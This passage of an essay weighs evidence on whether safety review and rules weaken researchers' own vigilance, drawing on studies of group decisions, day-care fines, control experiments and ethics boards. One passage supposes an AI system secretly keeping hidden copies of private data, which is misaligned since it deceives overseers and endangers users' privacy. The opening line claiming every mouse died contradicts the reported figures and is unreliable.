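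Of the 124 people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of the 128 people in groups. Every mouse in every group died. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer.

To explain this result, let the value of €10 to a participant be 1, and let *c* be the moral weight she gives to the mice's deaths, in the same units. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that all seven others refuse the money, in which case her own refusal would save the mice. If she takes the money, she ends up with 1 − *c*. If she refuses, she ends up with 0 when the mice survive and −*c* when they die anyway, which averages −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is therefore at least as good for her as refusing when *c* is at most 1/*p*. If she is sure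 that her choice decides whether the mice die, she takes the money only if *c* is at most 1, but if she puts the chance at 10%, she takes it even if *c* is as high as 10.

Participants who thought their own choice was less likely to matter took the money more often (a rank correlation of −0.54), though 17.9% of those who were certain they could not save the mice refused it. Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9% would have taken the money if each had decided alone about all eight mice.

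In the charity version, people in groups became more selfish when they made the same decision a second time, while people deciding alone did not. In another variant, people chose one after another and could see earlier choices. Once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them did too.

In the mouse groups, one person taking the money was enough to cause the harm, whereas in safety checking one person finding the fault can be enough to prevent it. The reasoning about *p* still applies, because the engineer's check matters only if nobody else would catch the fault. If she thinks others have a 90% chance of catching it, the expected benefit of her check falls to a tenth of what it would be if she were the only safeguard, and she may no longer think it worth a day's work.

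That would be a sensible use of her time if the 90% were correct, but the figure is badly wrong for the folder because the committee has never seen the log. She can make this mistake without caring any less about harm, so telling her what the committee examined might do more good than reminding her of her duty.

### Following advice

Approval resembles advice that a project is safe enough to continue, and people who follow advice appear to escape some of the blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a UN platform for offsetting carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or advice to be generous, written by either a person or GPT-4, while others read none. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices and could spend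 up to 20 points of their own to punish each one. Each point they spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

The judges spent 5.41 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less (4.34 points) if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and more (6.12 points) if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no difference to the punishment.

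Leib and colleagues also asked the judges to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the adviser). The average was 37.8 when someone followed a human's selfish advice and 15.9 when someone acted selfishly against a human's generous advice. When the selfish advice came from an AI, the average was slightly lower, at 35.7. In every case the judges held the person who chose mainly responsible. Leib and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory and note that the scale may have led people to see responsibility as a fixed total. The judges could not use it to say that both the adviser and the person advised were fully responsible.

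If people judge researchers in the same way, a researcher who defies a committee's warning can expect more blame than one who never asked for advice, so she has a reason to take the warning seriously. If she obeys, she can expect less blame for any harm that follows, including harm the committee overlooked. She therefore has a strong reason to do what the committee says and a weaker one to look for other problems. However, the experiment measured only what observers thought, and none of them knew what the people who made the choices felt.

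### Checking after someone else

Experiments on inspection are closer to the engineer's situation, because they measure the search for faults directly. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects, and the researchers compared how many of those five each group found.

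People working alone found 4.2 defects on average, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. Yet both groups spent about the same time searching, covered almost the whole of each board and said they had tried hard. Cymek and her co-authors suggest that people working with the robot kept searching the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

This is the reverse of Cymek's later experiment with human teams, in which effort fell but detection did not. Time spent and faults found can evidently change independently, so an institution that records only time spent on safety checks could miss a loss of vigilance. The robot study was small, though, and its main result depends on only five defects per person.

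Hospitals provide evidence from everyday work, as many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a child receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Other staff then compared these observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. In 92.5% of these cases a second nurse checked the dose, but the first nurse had shared information that could influence the result, for example by saying what the dose should be. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. Where double-checking was compulsory, doses that got it had about as many errors as doses that got an incomplete check or none. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to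 21% higher. When nurses double-checked doses that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower.

The study shows that a hospital can have a very high rate of double-checking even when almost none of the checks have the independence that makes a second check valuable. It cannot show that making a check compulsory makes it ineffective, because nurses who choose to ask for a second check may be more careful in general, or may ask when a check is particularly useful. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well they work.

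The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) made a more general case against extra safeguards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which concerns guards at nuclear sites. Guards may shirk because they rely on other guards, much as product managers sometimes assume that another team has checked for harm. Each new guard might also be a thief or saboteur. If each has an independent 1% chance of being one, a force of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one. Finally, an organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks.

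Sagan's argument rests on theory and cases, so it shows how extra guards could reduce security, but not how often they do. The danger from insiders hardly applies to a review committee, whose members seldom handle the hazard. The danger of greater risk-taking does, because a team might attempt a more hazardous experiment if it expects the committee to stop anything too dangerous. There would then be more harms to catch and fewer people looking for them.

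### When review does net harm

Whether a loss of vigilance makes a project less safe depends on how much the reviewers catch. Suppose a researcher without review catches a share *v*₀ of all potential harms. With review, she catches a share *v*₁ and the reviewers catch a share *r*. Assume for now that what she catches and what they catch are independent, so the reviewers are just as likely to catch a harm she misses as one she finds.

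A harm gets through only if both miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *r*). The share caught under review is therefore

1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *r*) = *r* + *v*₁(1 − *r*).

Review backfires if this is less than *v*₀. Subtracting *r* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *r* gives the condition

*v*₁ < (*v*₀ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose a researcher catches 60% of harms on her own. If reviewers catch 50%, review does net harm only if her own rate falls below (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, a loss of more than two-thirds of her vigilance. If reviewers catch only 20%, that threshold rises to (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5, so review does net harm if her rate falls below 50%.

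| Share of harms reviewers catch (*r*) | Review backfires if the researcher's share falls below | Vigilance she can lose first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | None |
| 10% | 56% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 30% | 43% | 29% |
| 40% | 33% | 44% |
| 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 60% | 0% | All of it |

The same drop in a researcher's vigilance can be harmless at one institution and dangerous at another, depending on how many harms reviewers catch. For example, a researcher might catch 60 of 100 potential harms when working alone, but only 40% of the harms that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 50, she catches 20 of the remaining 50, for a total of 70, ten more than she would catch alone. If they catch only 20, she catches 32 of the remaining 80, for a total of 52, eight fewer than she would catch alone.

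The robot experiment gives a rough idea of realistic numbers. On average, people caught 4.2 of the five defects (84%) when working alone and 3.3 (66%) when inspecting after the robot. If those rates held for all defects, a first inspector would need to catch more than 53% independently to make up for the loss. A reasonably good robot could do that, and the pair would then catch more defects than a person working alone, even though the person caught fewer than before. Nobody has measured *v*₀, *v*₁ or *r* for researchers and review committees.

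The formula also counts all harms equally, although missing one disaster may matter more than catching fifty minor problems. It assumes that the number of hazards stays the same, too. If researchers respond to review by attempting riskier work, as Sagan's argument suggests they might, the threshold is too forgiving. For example, the researcher alone misses 40 of 100 harms. If she catches only 40 under review and reviewers catch half of the rest, together they miss 30. But if the number of hazards rose by more than a third, they would miss more than she did alone. Review can also reduce hazards by discouraging dangerous proposals or stopping them.

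### Shared blind spots and narrow scope

Reviewers' judgments are unlikely to be fully independent of the researcher's, because reviewers usually learn about a project from the person who wants to carry it out. If she has not noticed a danger, she will leave it out of her description, so reviewers will often miss it too. Reviewers may also have training similar to hers and the same ideas about what counts as harm.

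When a researcher and her reviewers tend to miss the same harms, the reviewers' success rate overstates what they add. They add only the share of harms that they catch and she misses. Review does net harm if the share she catches falls by more than that.

Suppose half of all harms are obvious and half are obscure. Working alone, the researcher catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the obscure ones, or 60% overall. Reviewers catch 80% and 20%, or 50% overall. If review reduces her vigilance by the same proportion for both kinds, fewer harms are caught than if she worked alone once her own overall catch rate drops below about 29%, compared with 20% if her misses and the reviewers' were independent overall. In the extreme case, the reviewers catch nothing that she would have missed alone, so any fall in her vigilance that they do not fully cover leaves the project less safe than it would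 have been without them.

Reviewers who look for what researchers tend to overlook have the opposite effect. If they caught 20% of the obvious harms and 80% of the obscure ones, their average catch rate would still be 50%, but the threshold would fall to about 15%.

A narrow remit lowers *r* in a more straightforward way. In the formula, *r* is the proportion of *all* harms that reviewers catch, and that total includes harms they have no authority to consider or no opportunity to see. If a committee catches 80% of the harms within its remit, but its remit covers only a quarter of all harms, then *r* is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the threshold is 50%. A researcher who hears that the committee is very good at its job, and doesn't realise how little of the project it covers, could easily relax by more than that.

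Where she relaxes matters a great deal. Of 100 harms, 25 fall within this committee's remit and 75 outside it. If she stops looking for the 25 but stays as alert as before to the rest, the committee catches 20 and she catches 45. The total of 65 is still better than the 60 she would have caught alone. But if she becomes less vigilant everywhere and catches only 40% of the harms in each group, the total drops to 52, because nobody else catches what she now misses among the 75.

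## When a moral question becomes a question of rules

Suppose the engineer is not counting on anyone else to open the log. She has met all eleven conditions the committee attached to its approval. None of them covers stray folders, so she carries on without asking whether this one could be a sign of something that will hurt people. If she would have asked without the list, a compliance mindset has crowded out the question.

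Economists have studied a similar problem with fines and payments. In the standard economic model, a fine makes an action more expensive, so people do less of it, whatever moral reasons they already had for avoiding it. Motivation crowding theory holds that the fine can also weaken or strengthen those moral reasons. Richard Titmuss's book *The Gift Relationship* made the idea well known by arguing that paying for blood could replace donors' wish to help with a "market mentality". Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, recall that few economists believed him, partly because he had little hard evidence.

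### Fines for late parents

The most famous evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at 4 p.m. If a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child, but the contract set no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for 20 weeks. At the start of week 5, six centres picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

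The fine was low. Illegal parking cost 75 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents rarely came after half past four, so the latest of them paid about what a babysitter would have charged for the half-hour. The weekly counts give these averages:

| Period | Late pick-ups per week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
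| First four weeks of the fine (5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Before the fine, parents at the six centres were late for roughly one pick-up in twenty. By the later weeks of the fine they were late for about one in nine, and they were late just as often after the centres removed it.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents learned how little they risked by being late. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled their child. From the fine, they inferred that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. They tested this gradually over three or four weeks and found that nothing else happened, so they had no reason to become more punctual when the fine was removed. This explanation works for parents who are entirely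 selfish.

The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents who had seen the teacher as a generous person they shouldn't take advantage of could now see her as selling a service, and buy as much of it as they liked. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed, when the teacher was again staying late for nothing. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

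The two explanations have different implications for safety review. Under the first, a researcher might discover that the only penalty for skipping a check is a reminder by email. If she was careful only because she feared something worse, she will check less, but she won't feel less responsible than before, because she never felt responsible. Only the second explanation involves researchers feeling less responsible. If it is correct, abolishing a badly designed review might not restore the care that researchers took before, although four weeks is a short time to look for a recovery.

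### Later fines with different results

The result has not held up everywhere. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, turned the study into written scenarios and asked people recruited online how they would behave. Fines reduced how late people expected to be, and the researchers did not see the change in moral concerns that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. These were initial results, and people may be poor at predicting their own lateness, but the scenarios do test the reasoning that made the original study persuasive.

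A real fine also worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town began to charge for them. The 2012 figure is extrapolated from the 11 centres with usable records. In those centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, although they rose in three of them. The study had no comparison group.

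The town had prepared its fine very differently. A working group that included parents and staff spent a year on it. The town explained the fine mainly by the trouble lateness caused staff, who had their own families to get home to. Parents paid between €1 and €10 for each quarter of an hour they were late, depending on their income, so an hour could cost a rich family €40. The town also reserved the right to exclude the children of persistently late parents, but did not say exactly when it would do so.

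Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can tell which mattered. A conventional economist could say the fine was big enough to work. Parents in Asnières were also far more punctual to begin with, arriving late for only about 0.6% of pick-ups.

### Weak sanctions and the business frame

The day-care researchers counted late parents and had to guess what the parents were thinking. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) examined people's thinking more directly in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, the closest experimental test of the compliance mindset. Participants played the manager of a factory that released toxic gas. Firms in the industry had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean the gas, and each participant decided how far to honour the agreement. Any one firm would save money by ignoring it, but if they all did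 so, everyone would be worse off. Some participants heard nothing about enforcement, while others were told that there would be inspections, with a small chance of being caught and a small fine.

In each of the first two studies, participants cooperated less under the weak sanction than with no sanction. In the second study, participants facing a sanction were also more inclined to see their choice as a business decision than an ethical one.

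Tenbrunsel and Messick explain this in two stages. The existence of a sanction affects whether people think they face a business decision or an ethical one, and they then apply the standard for that kind of decision. A manager who sees a business decision compares the cost of running the equipment with the likely fine, so a weak fine makes polluting look like good value, while a strong one would deter him. A manager who sees an ethical decision gives the fine little weight. A third study examined this second stage. Weber, Kopelman and Messick later built a more general theory on the same idea in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*. They propose that people ask themselves, often without noticing, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A rule can change the answer by changing what kind of situation people think they are in.

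This is good evidence that enforcement can change how people see a decision, but the engineer's situation is different. The factory managers knew they were breaking an agreement and had to decide whether it was worth the fine. The engineer is asking whether something is allowed, and she has broken no rule. Her position may be more dangerous, since she has no violation to feel uneasy about. But she doesn't face a fine, and a committee's conditions usually concern harm to people, which might remind her that the decision is also an ethical one.

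Ethical wording does not reliably make people behave better. In *Framing Effects in an Emissions Trading Experiment with Voluntary Compliance*, Cason and Raymond (2010) had participants report their own "emissions", inspected some at random and fined those who had under-reported. Compliance was significantly lower when the experimenters described the task in environmental terms. A review committee therefore cannot assume that using ethical language in its forms will make applicants think ethically.

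The message a sanction sends may also matter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission often settles cases with firms that pay without admitting or denying fault. Sooy (2016) reports in *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* that opponents think such settlements reduce fines to a "cost of business". A committee that answers every breach by asking for a corrected form runs a similar risk, because nobody has to say that something wrong happened.

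### The hidden costs of control

Rules can also set a minimum that people then treat as enough. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) by pairing students as "principals" and "agents". The agent had 120 points and could give any number to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent would give only what was required, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set a minimum.

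Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 12 points on average, compared with 25 without it. When it was 10, the averages were about 17.5 and 23, and when it was 20, they were close to equal, at about 25 and 27. The minimum forced the meanest agents to give more, but generous agents cut back by a larger total amount. Many of those who cut back said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom.

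In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two lower levels of control four times, with 476 people in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original, showing a much weaker reaction. Some agents still gave less under control, but usually not by enough to make control a bad choice for the principal. The reaction therefore seems real for some people, and its average size depends heavily on who takes part.

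The parallel in safety review is a researcher who does the ten checks on the committee's list but skips five others she would have done on her own.

### When incentives weaken or strengthen moral motives

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments on how incentives interact with social preferences, their term for altruism, fairness, ethical commitments and other motives for helping people at some personal sacrifice. They found that incentives sometimes strengthen these motives ("crowding in") but more often weaken them ("crowding out"). They count any weakening of these motives as crowding out, even when the incentive improves behaviour overall.

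Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give four ways in which incentives can affect moral motives. First, people may infer from an incentive what the person who imposed it is like, or thinks of them. Second, they may take it as a cue to how to behave in this kind of situation, as Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants seem to have done. Third, they may resent a loss of autonomy, or enjoy a task less once somebody rewards them for it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment in which children under two eagerly fetched objects for an adult, but their rate of helping fell by 40% after the experimenters had rewarded them with a toy for helping. Fourth, living under incentives for a long time may change the values that people learn.

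Some simple arithmetic shows why weak penalties are particularly risky. Suppose a researcher does *C* hours of checking a week out of conscience. The mere existence of a penalty for skipping checks reduces this by *k* hours, however small the penalty is. Let *s* be the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance of being caught, and let each unit of *s* add *b* hours of checking. She now does

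*C* − *k* + *bs*

hours, which is more than *C* only if *s* is greater than *k*/*b*. If *C* is 10, *k* is 4 and every €100 of expected penalty adds one hour, a penalty of €200 leaves her checking for eight hours, two fewer than with no penalty at all. She returns to ten hours at €400 and reaches twelve at €600.

This would explain why a small fine failed in Haifa and a larger one could succeed in Asnières. Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern with rewards. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and offered some of them extra money for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered nothing extra.

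Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that the loss may also grow with the size of the incentive. If each unit of *s* adds *b* hours of checking but removes *m* hours of conscientious checking, the total becomes *C* − *k* + (*b* − *m*)*s*. When *m* is larger than *b*, heavier penalties reduce the total. When an incentive strengthens moral motives, *k* or *m* is negative, and even a weak penalty can help. They report that this sometimes happens in experiments on shared funds, when group members spend their own money to fine those who contribute too little.

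No penalty can depend on checks that reviewers cannot observe, so *b* is zero for those checks. The researcher then does *C* − *k* hours of them, and raising the penalty cannot restore the lost *k* hours. An institution can therefore increase the checks it records while researchers do fewer of the ones it doesn't, such as opening a log that nobody asked about.

### What matters for safety review

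Distrust is probably a smaller problem for safety review than in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, where each principal chose whether to restrict one particular agent, who could reasonably take it personally. A committee that reviews every project of a certain kind does not single out any one researcher, though scientists who think a review unfair may still resent it. The danger should be greater when a company imposes new controls on a team that had worked well on trust. Deschamps and Pénin cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions reduced cooperation, particularly among people who had trusted one another a great deal.

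A more serious risk is that the rules look complete. Parents in Haifa had an incomplete contract, and they may have read the notice about the fine as the missing clause. Asnières kept some uncertainty by not specifying when it might exclude a child. Like the Haifa parents, a researcher who receives eleven numbered conditions may conclude that the committee has thought of everything that matters. Feldman (2018) argues that otherwise good people tend to behave badly when they are only partly aware of the ethical side of what they do, or can deceive themselves about it. A fully ticked list could create such a situation. If the approval named what the committee had not examined, the researcher would find it harder to treat the list as her whole duty.

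The arithmetic suggests that a token penalty for breaking the committee's conditions could be worse than none. But a severe penalty for missing paperwork gives people a strong reason to perfect their paperwork, which takes time from other work. If researchers are also penalized for the problems they report, they have a reason not to look for problems. Strong penalties therefore make most sense for requirements that a reviewer can verify and that actually protect people, such as stopping a run when it reaches a set limit.

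Explaining the harm behind a rule takes little effort, and it may help researchers recognise dangers that the rule does not cover. An engineer who knows only that the system must not write to folder A will ignore what it writes to folder B. If she knows that the committee was worried about the system keeping hidden copies of private data, writes to folder B should alarm her too. However, the evidence that explanations preserve moral motives is weak, because it comes largely from Asnières, where the explanation came with a larger fine and a threat of exclusion. An experimenter could easily test whether explanations have this effect by giving every engineer the same conditions and explaining the reasons to a randomly chosen half.

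### How rules can support conscience

Rules can support good motives as well as threaten them, because many people want to act well but cannot afford to do so alone. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, by Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, examines diesel emissions from American trucks. The industry had many small firms, fierce competition, expensive clean technology and weak regulation, and social norms and pressures were not enough to clean it up. A trucking company that buys a cleaner engine when its rivals do not may lose business to them. A rule that binds every firm removes that disadvantage.

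The engineer could be in the same position. Her manager wants the system finished by Friday, and a colleague who never investigates odd folders always finishes on time. If a rule bars the release of any system until someone has explained every unexpected file, she can spend the day investigating without having to defend her decision or look slow. The rule lets her do what she already thought was right, though it doesn't make her more conscientious.

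Rules can also teach people what counts as wrong. In experiments on conservation, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate, and disapproved more of others who failed to, when a formal sanctioning system existed. If the fine in Haifa removed parents' guilt, it had the opposite effect. People also often obey rules that nobody enforces. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory that people follow the law because they regard the authorities as entitled to make it and because they want to act in line with their own morality. On this view, people who consider the rules legitimate will comply even when they are unlikely to be caught.

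That makes legitimacy especially valuable for checks that reviewers cannot see, which penalties cannot enforce. But respect for the rules will not make anyone look for dangers the rules leave out.

### From parents and students to professionals

Parents in Haifa paid a small charge for a teacher's time and could see the inconvenience they caused. Researchers rarely pay a safety committee, and the harm at stake may be severe, distant and uncertain. Approval may feel like permission, but hardly anyone would think they had bought the right to injure someone. The idea that a fine becomes a price therefore applies poorly to safety review. The idea that people infer the limits of their obligations from the rules applies better, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying for a service.

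Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, defend laboratory work of this kind by citing a comparison that found similar effects in laboratory and field studies across several areas of research. This offers some reassurance about artificial settings in general. But unlike students, professionals have training, colleagues whose respect they value and a reputation for careful work. These differences could matter a lot here, because professionals might have more moral motivation to lose, or be less likely to lose it.

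The few workplace examples are suggestive. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and that annual sick days later rose from 6,432 to 13,431. Some firefighters may have come to see the 15 days as an allowance to use up, much as a researcher may feel free to go right up to the committee's limits. But many were apparently angry about the new system, and anger alone could explain the increase.

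Hospitals are a better comparison. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite research finding that hospital stays became longer after Norway introduced fines to shorten them, while an English policy that appealed to hospital managers' pride and shame greatly shortened stays. The countries differed in many other ways, so this is not a clean test of fines against reputation, but it shows that incentives can backfire in large professional organisations as well as in day-care centres.

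Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, observes that most studies show incentives leading to worse social outcomes, but that the mechanism "remains largely hidden". She urges economists to study local institutions and norms, because people in different societies attach different meanings to the same payment. An approval letter could also mean different things in different laboratories. Researchers might see it as the start of a conversation about risk where senior scientists talk openly about near misses, but as the end of that conversation where speed is prized.

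## Review boards for research on people

Researchers who study people have worked under formal review for longer than almost anyone else. Before review was introduced, patients and volunteers depended almost entirely on the investigator's conscience, so that period gives some idea of what researchers' sense of responsibility could achieve by itself.

### Conscience before committees

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article describing 22 medical studies that he considered unethical or questionable. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with throat infections, although they knew it could prevent rheumatic fever. In another, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would be getting "some cells". The investigators worked at renowned institutions. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler report in *Laying ethical foundations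 for clinical research* that Beecher left out the investigators' names to spare them criminal proceedings.

He also read 100 consecutive articles from 1964 in what he called an excellent journal and judged that 12 raised serious ethical concerns, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. One man's judgment of published articles is a crude measure, but it suggests that serious lapses were fairly common among respected doctors.

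Beecher nevertheless thought that an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator protected people better than rules could. He doubted that anyone could obtain fully informed consent, and he did not favour review committees. His own career is an argument against relying on conscience. He admitted in 1965 that others could have criticised past work in his laboratory, and he never acknowledged the research he had done on people for the CIA. In *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist*, El-Hai (2017) leaves readers to decide whether his turn to ethics was hypocrisy or the enlightenment of a flawed man.

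Supporters of review drew the opposite lesson from such scandals. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, a paper for behaviour analysts, states their principle that the person who runs a study should not also decide whether it is ethical.

Review had begun before Beecher's article. *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* (Homedes and Ugalde, 2025) traces it to 1953, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to require a panel's approval for clinical research on its own premises. The Public Health Service extended the requirement to research it funded elsewhere in February 1966, four months before the article appeared. But Harkness and colleagues credit Beecher with a significant role in the federal rules that followed.

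In 1972 a newspaper revealed that the Public Health Service had for decades left Black men in rural Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. A panel of doctors had looked at the study in 1969 and let it continue, so outside review had failed as well as the researchers' own consciences. In 1974 Congress passed the law that made institutions set up institutional review boards (IRBs).

### A protocol's route through a board

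Suppose a sociologist wants to interview nurses about medication errors. She fills in a form about how she will recruit them, get their consent and protect their identities. At a large American university, an administrator will probably compare the form with a checklist before any board member sees it. Laura Stark, who has observed board meetings, says in Wesleyan University's *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (2012) that members care above all about the quality of the consent process. The board therefore asks the sociologist to simplify her consent form and to promise that no hospital manager will learn who said what. She agrees, and the board approves the study.

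An approval letter from the University of the Cumberlands, reprinted in Malone-Gawu's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), leaves principal investigators responsible for ensuring that their studies follow university protocol. They must submit a new form if they change the location, key personnel, instruments or method of data collection, or substantially change the recruitment or consent documents. Boards also expect reports of "adverse events", such as an illness that the research may have caused, and can respond by demanding changes or stopping the study.

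The sociologist is formally responsible throughout, but the letter describes her responsibility largely as keeping to the plan. In the ninth interview, a nurse mentions that a colleague is often drunk on night shifts and that nobody has reported it. The sociologist has not changed her plan, and the research has not made anyone ill, so she has no obvious form to fill in. The promise of confidentiality that the board asked for now makes it harder to protect the patients.

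In *Ethics, Reflexivity, and "Ethically Important Moments" in Research* (2004), Marilys Guillemin and Lynn Gillam distinguish "procedural ethics", getting a committee's approval, from "ethics in practice", the decisions that come up during the research. In their example, a woman who has agreed to talk about her heart disease suddenly reveals that her husband abused their daughter. No committee could have told the interviewer what to say next. Guillemin and Gillam still see some value in the committee's form because it makes researchers think about risks in advance.

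An interviewer without a review board would have faced the same dilemma, so this gap is not crowding out. Crowding out would mean that the board's approval changed how an interviewer responds. For example, she might assume the board had dealt with confidentiality and move on to her next question, whereas without a board she would have stopped to think about the patients.

### The case against the boards

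Critics feared from the start that formal review would weaken researchers' own sense of responsibility. In a report on a 1966 conference, the sociologist Gresham Sykes warned that committees might become rubber stamps and wrote that "Effective responsibility cannot be equated with a signature on a piece of paper" (quoted in Schrag, 2011, *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*).

Carol Heimer and JuLeigh Petty's *Bureaucratic Ethics* (2010), a survey of research on IRBs, expresses in its title much the same worry, that legal regulation can turn ethics into a matter of following procedures. The sociologist Sarah Babb explained how this happened in *Regulating Human Research* (2020), based on interviews with dozens of people in the field. Zachary Schrag summarises her account in the AAUP's *Outsourcing Ethics*. Between 1998 and 2002, federal officials punished a series of institutions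 by withholding research money. Frightened universities, whose faculty boards could not keep up with the rules, hired specialist administrators. These administrators now check applications earlier and more thoroughly than the boards do, but against standard lists. Researchers take online courses that may teach them little, though the certificates give the university a record to show inspectors.

Babb's account is good evidence of what universities want from review, but weaker evidence about researchers' consciences, because a sociologist can take a useless course and still treat her interviewees with great care. The belief that review is mostly about compliance is now so familiar that Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj start from it in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, which tests whether language models could help researchers think about ethics.

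Shore explains how applicants end up guessing what a committee wants. Forms often exceed 30 pages, and committees tend to point out faults without saying how to fix them, so applicants copy the standard phrases they think will pass. They practise anticipating the committee, which may not help them anticipate harm.

Some committees have discouraged researchers from noticing things. One asked Shore how he would "ensure that you don't see things that were not specified" in his proposal. Schrag repeats a story about a committee member who told a graduate student to turn her face the other way, because some people in the group she was observing had not consented to the research. Both requests were meant to protect privacy, but a researcher who learns to look away from whatever she has no permission to study will also miss signs that someone is in danger.

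These are anecdotes, and critics tend to pass on the most absurd ones. Schrag acknowledges that his essay is a collection of complaints. He does not claim that most scholars in these fields share them, but he thinks the available figures suggest that a great many do. He also quotes the sociologist Charles Bosk, who argues that regulation trivialises research ethics by reducing it to consent documents and risks to subjects, and so dulls researchers' ability to think about the dilemmas they meet in the field. Bosk is claiming that regulation crowds out ethical thinking, and a survey could at least look for signs of that.

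### What ethnographers reported

Wynn (2011), in *Ethnographers’ Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, surveyed 315 researchers, mostly anthropologists in English-speaking countries. Ethnographers study people by spending long periods among them, and many saw ethics review introduced during their careers. Wynn herself left Princeton for fieldwork in Egypt in the 1990s without committee approval, but by the time she returned, students in her department were obtaining it. She wanted to compare researchers who had spent most of their careers without review with younger ones who had always worked under it.

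About three-quarters of those who had submitted a project said the committee had asked for no significant changes to their latest one. Another 20% said it had asked for major changes.

| Effect of the requested changes | On the quality of the research | On participants' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 12% | 8% |
| Neutral | 36% | 60% |
| Harmful | 52% | 32% |

Schrag cites the figures on welfare as evidence against review. But if 261 people had submitted a project, as Wynn reports, 20% of them is only about 52. In that case, about four people (8%) thought the changes would protect participants, and about 17 (32%) thought they would do harm. Asked about review in general, 56% of respondents agreed that it protects participants' rights and welfare, and half disagreed that it is an unwarranted intrusion on their autonomy.

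The ethnographers' reasons for submitting to review are more relevant to felt responsibility. In answer to an open question, 172 said they did it because they had to. Another 47 called it useful, important, a moral duty or standard practice, and nine wanted to protect themselves. Only five specifically mentioned protecting the people they studied. These answers don't establish that ethnographers had stopped caring, because the question was about why they filled in the form. Someone who cares a great deal about her informants may still fill it in only because the university won't release her grant otherwise.

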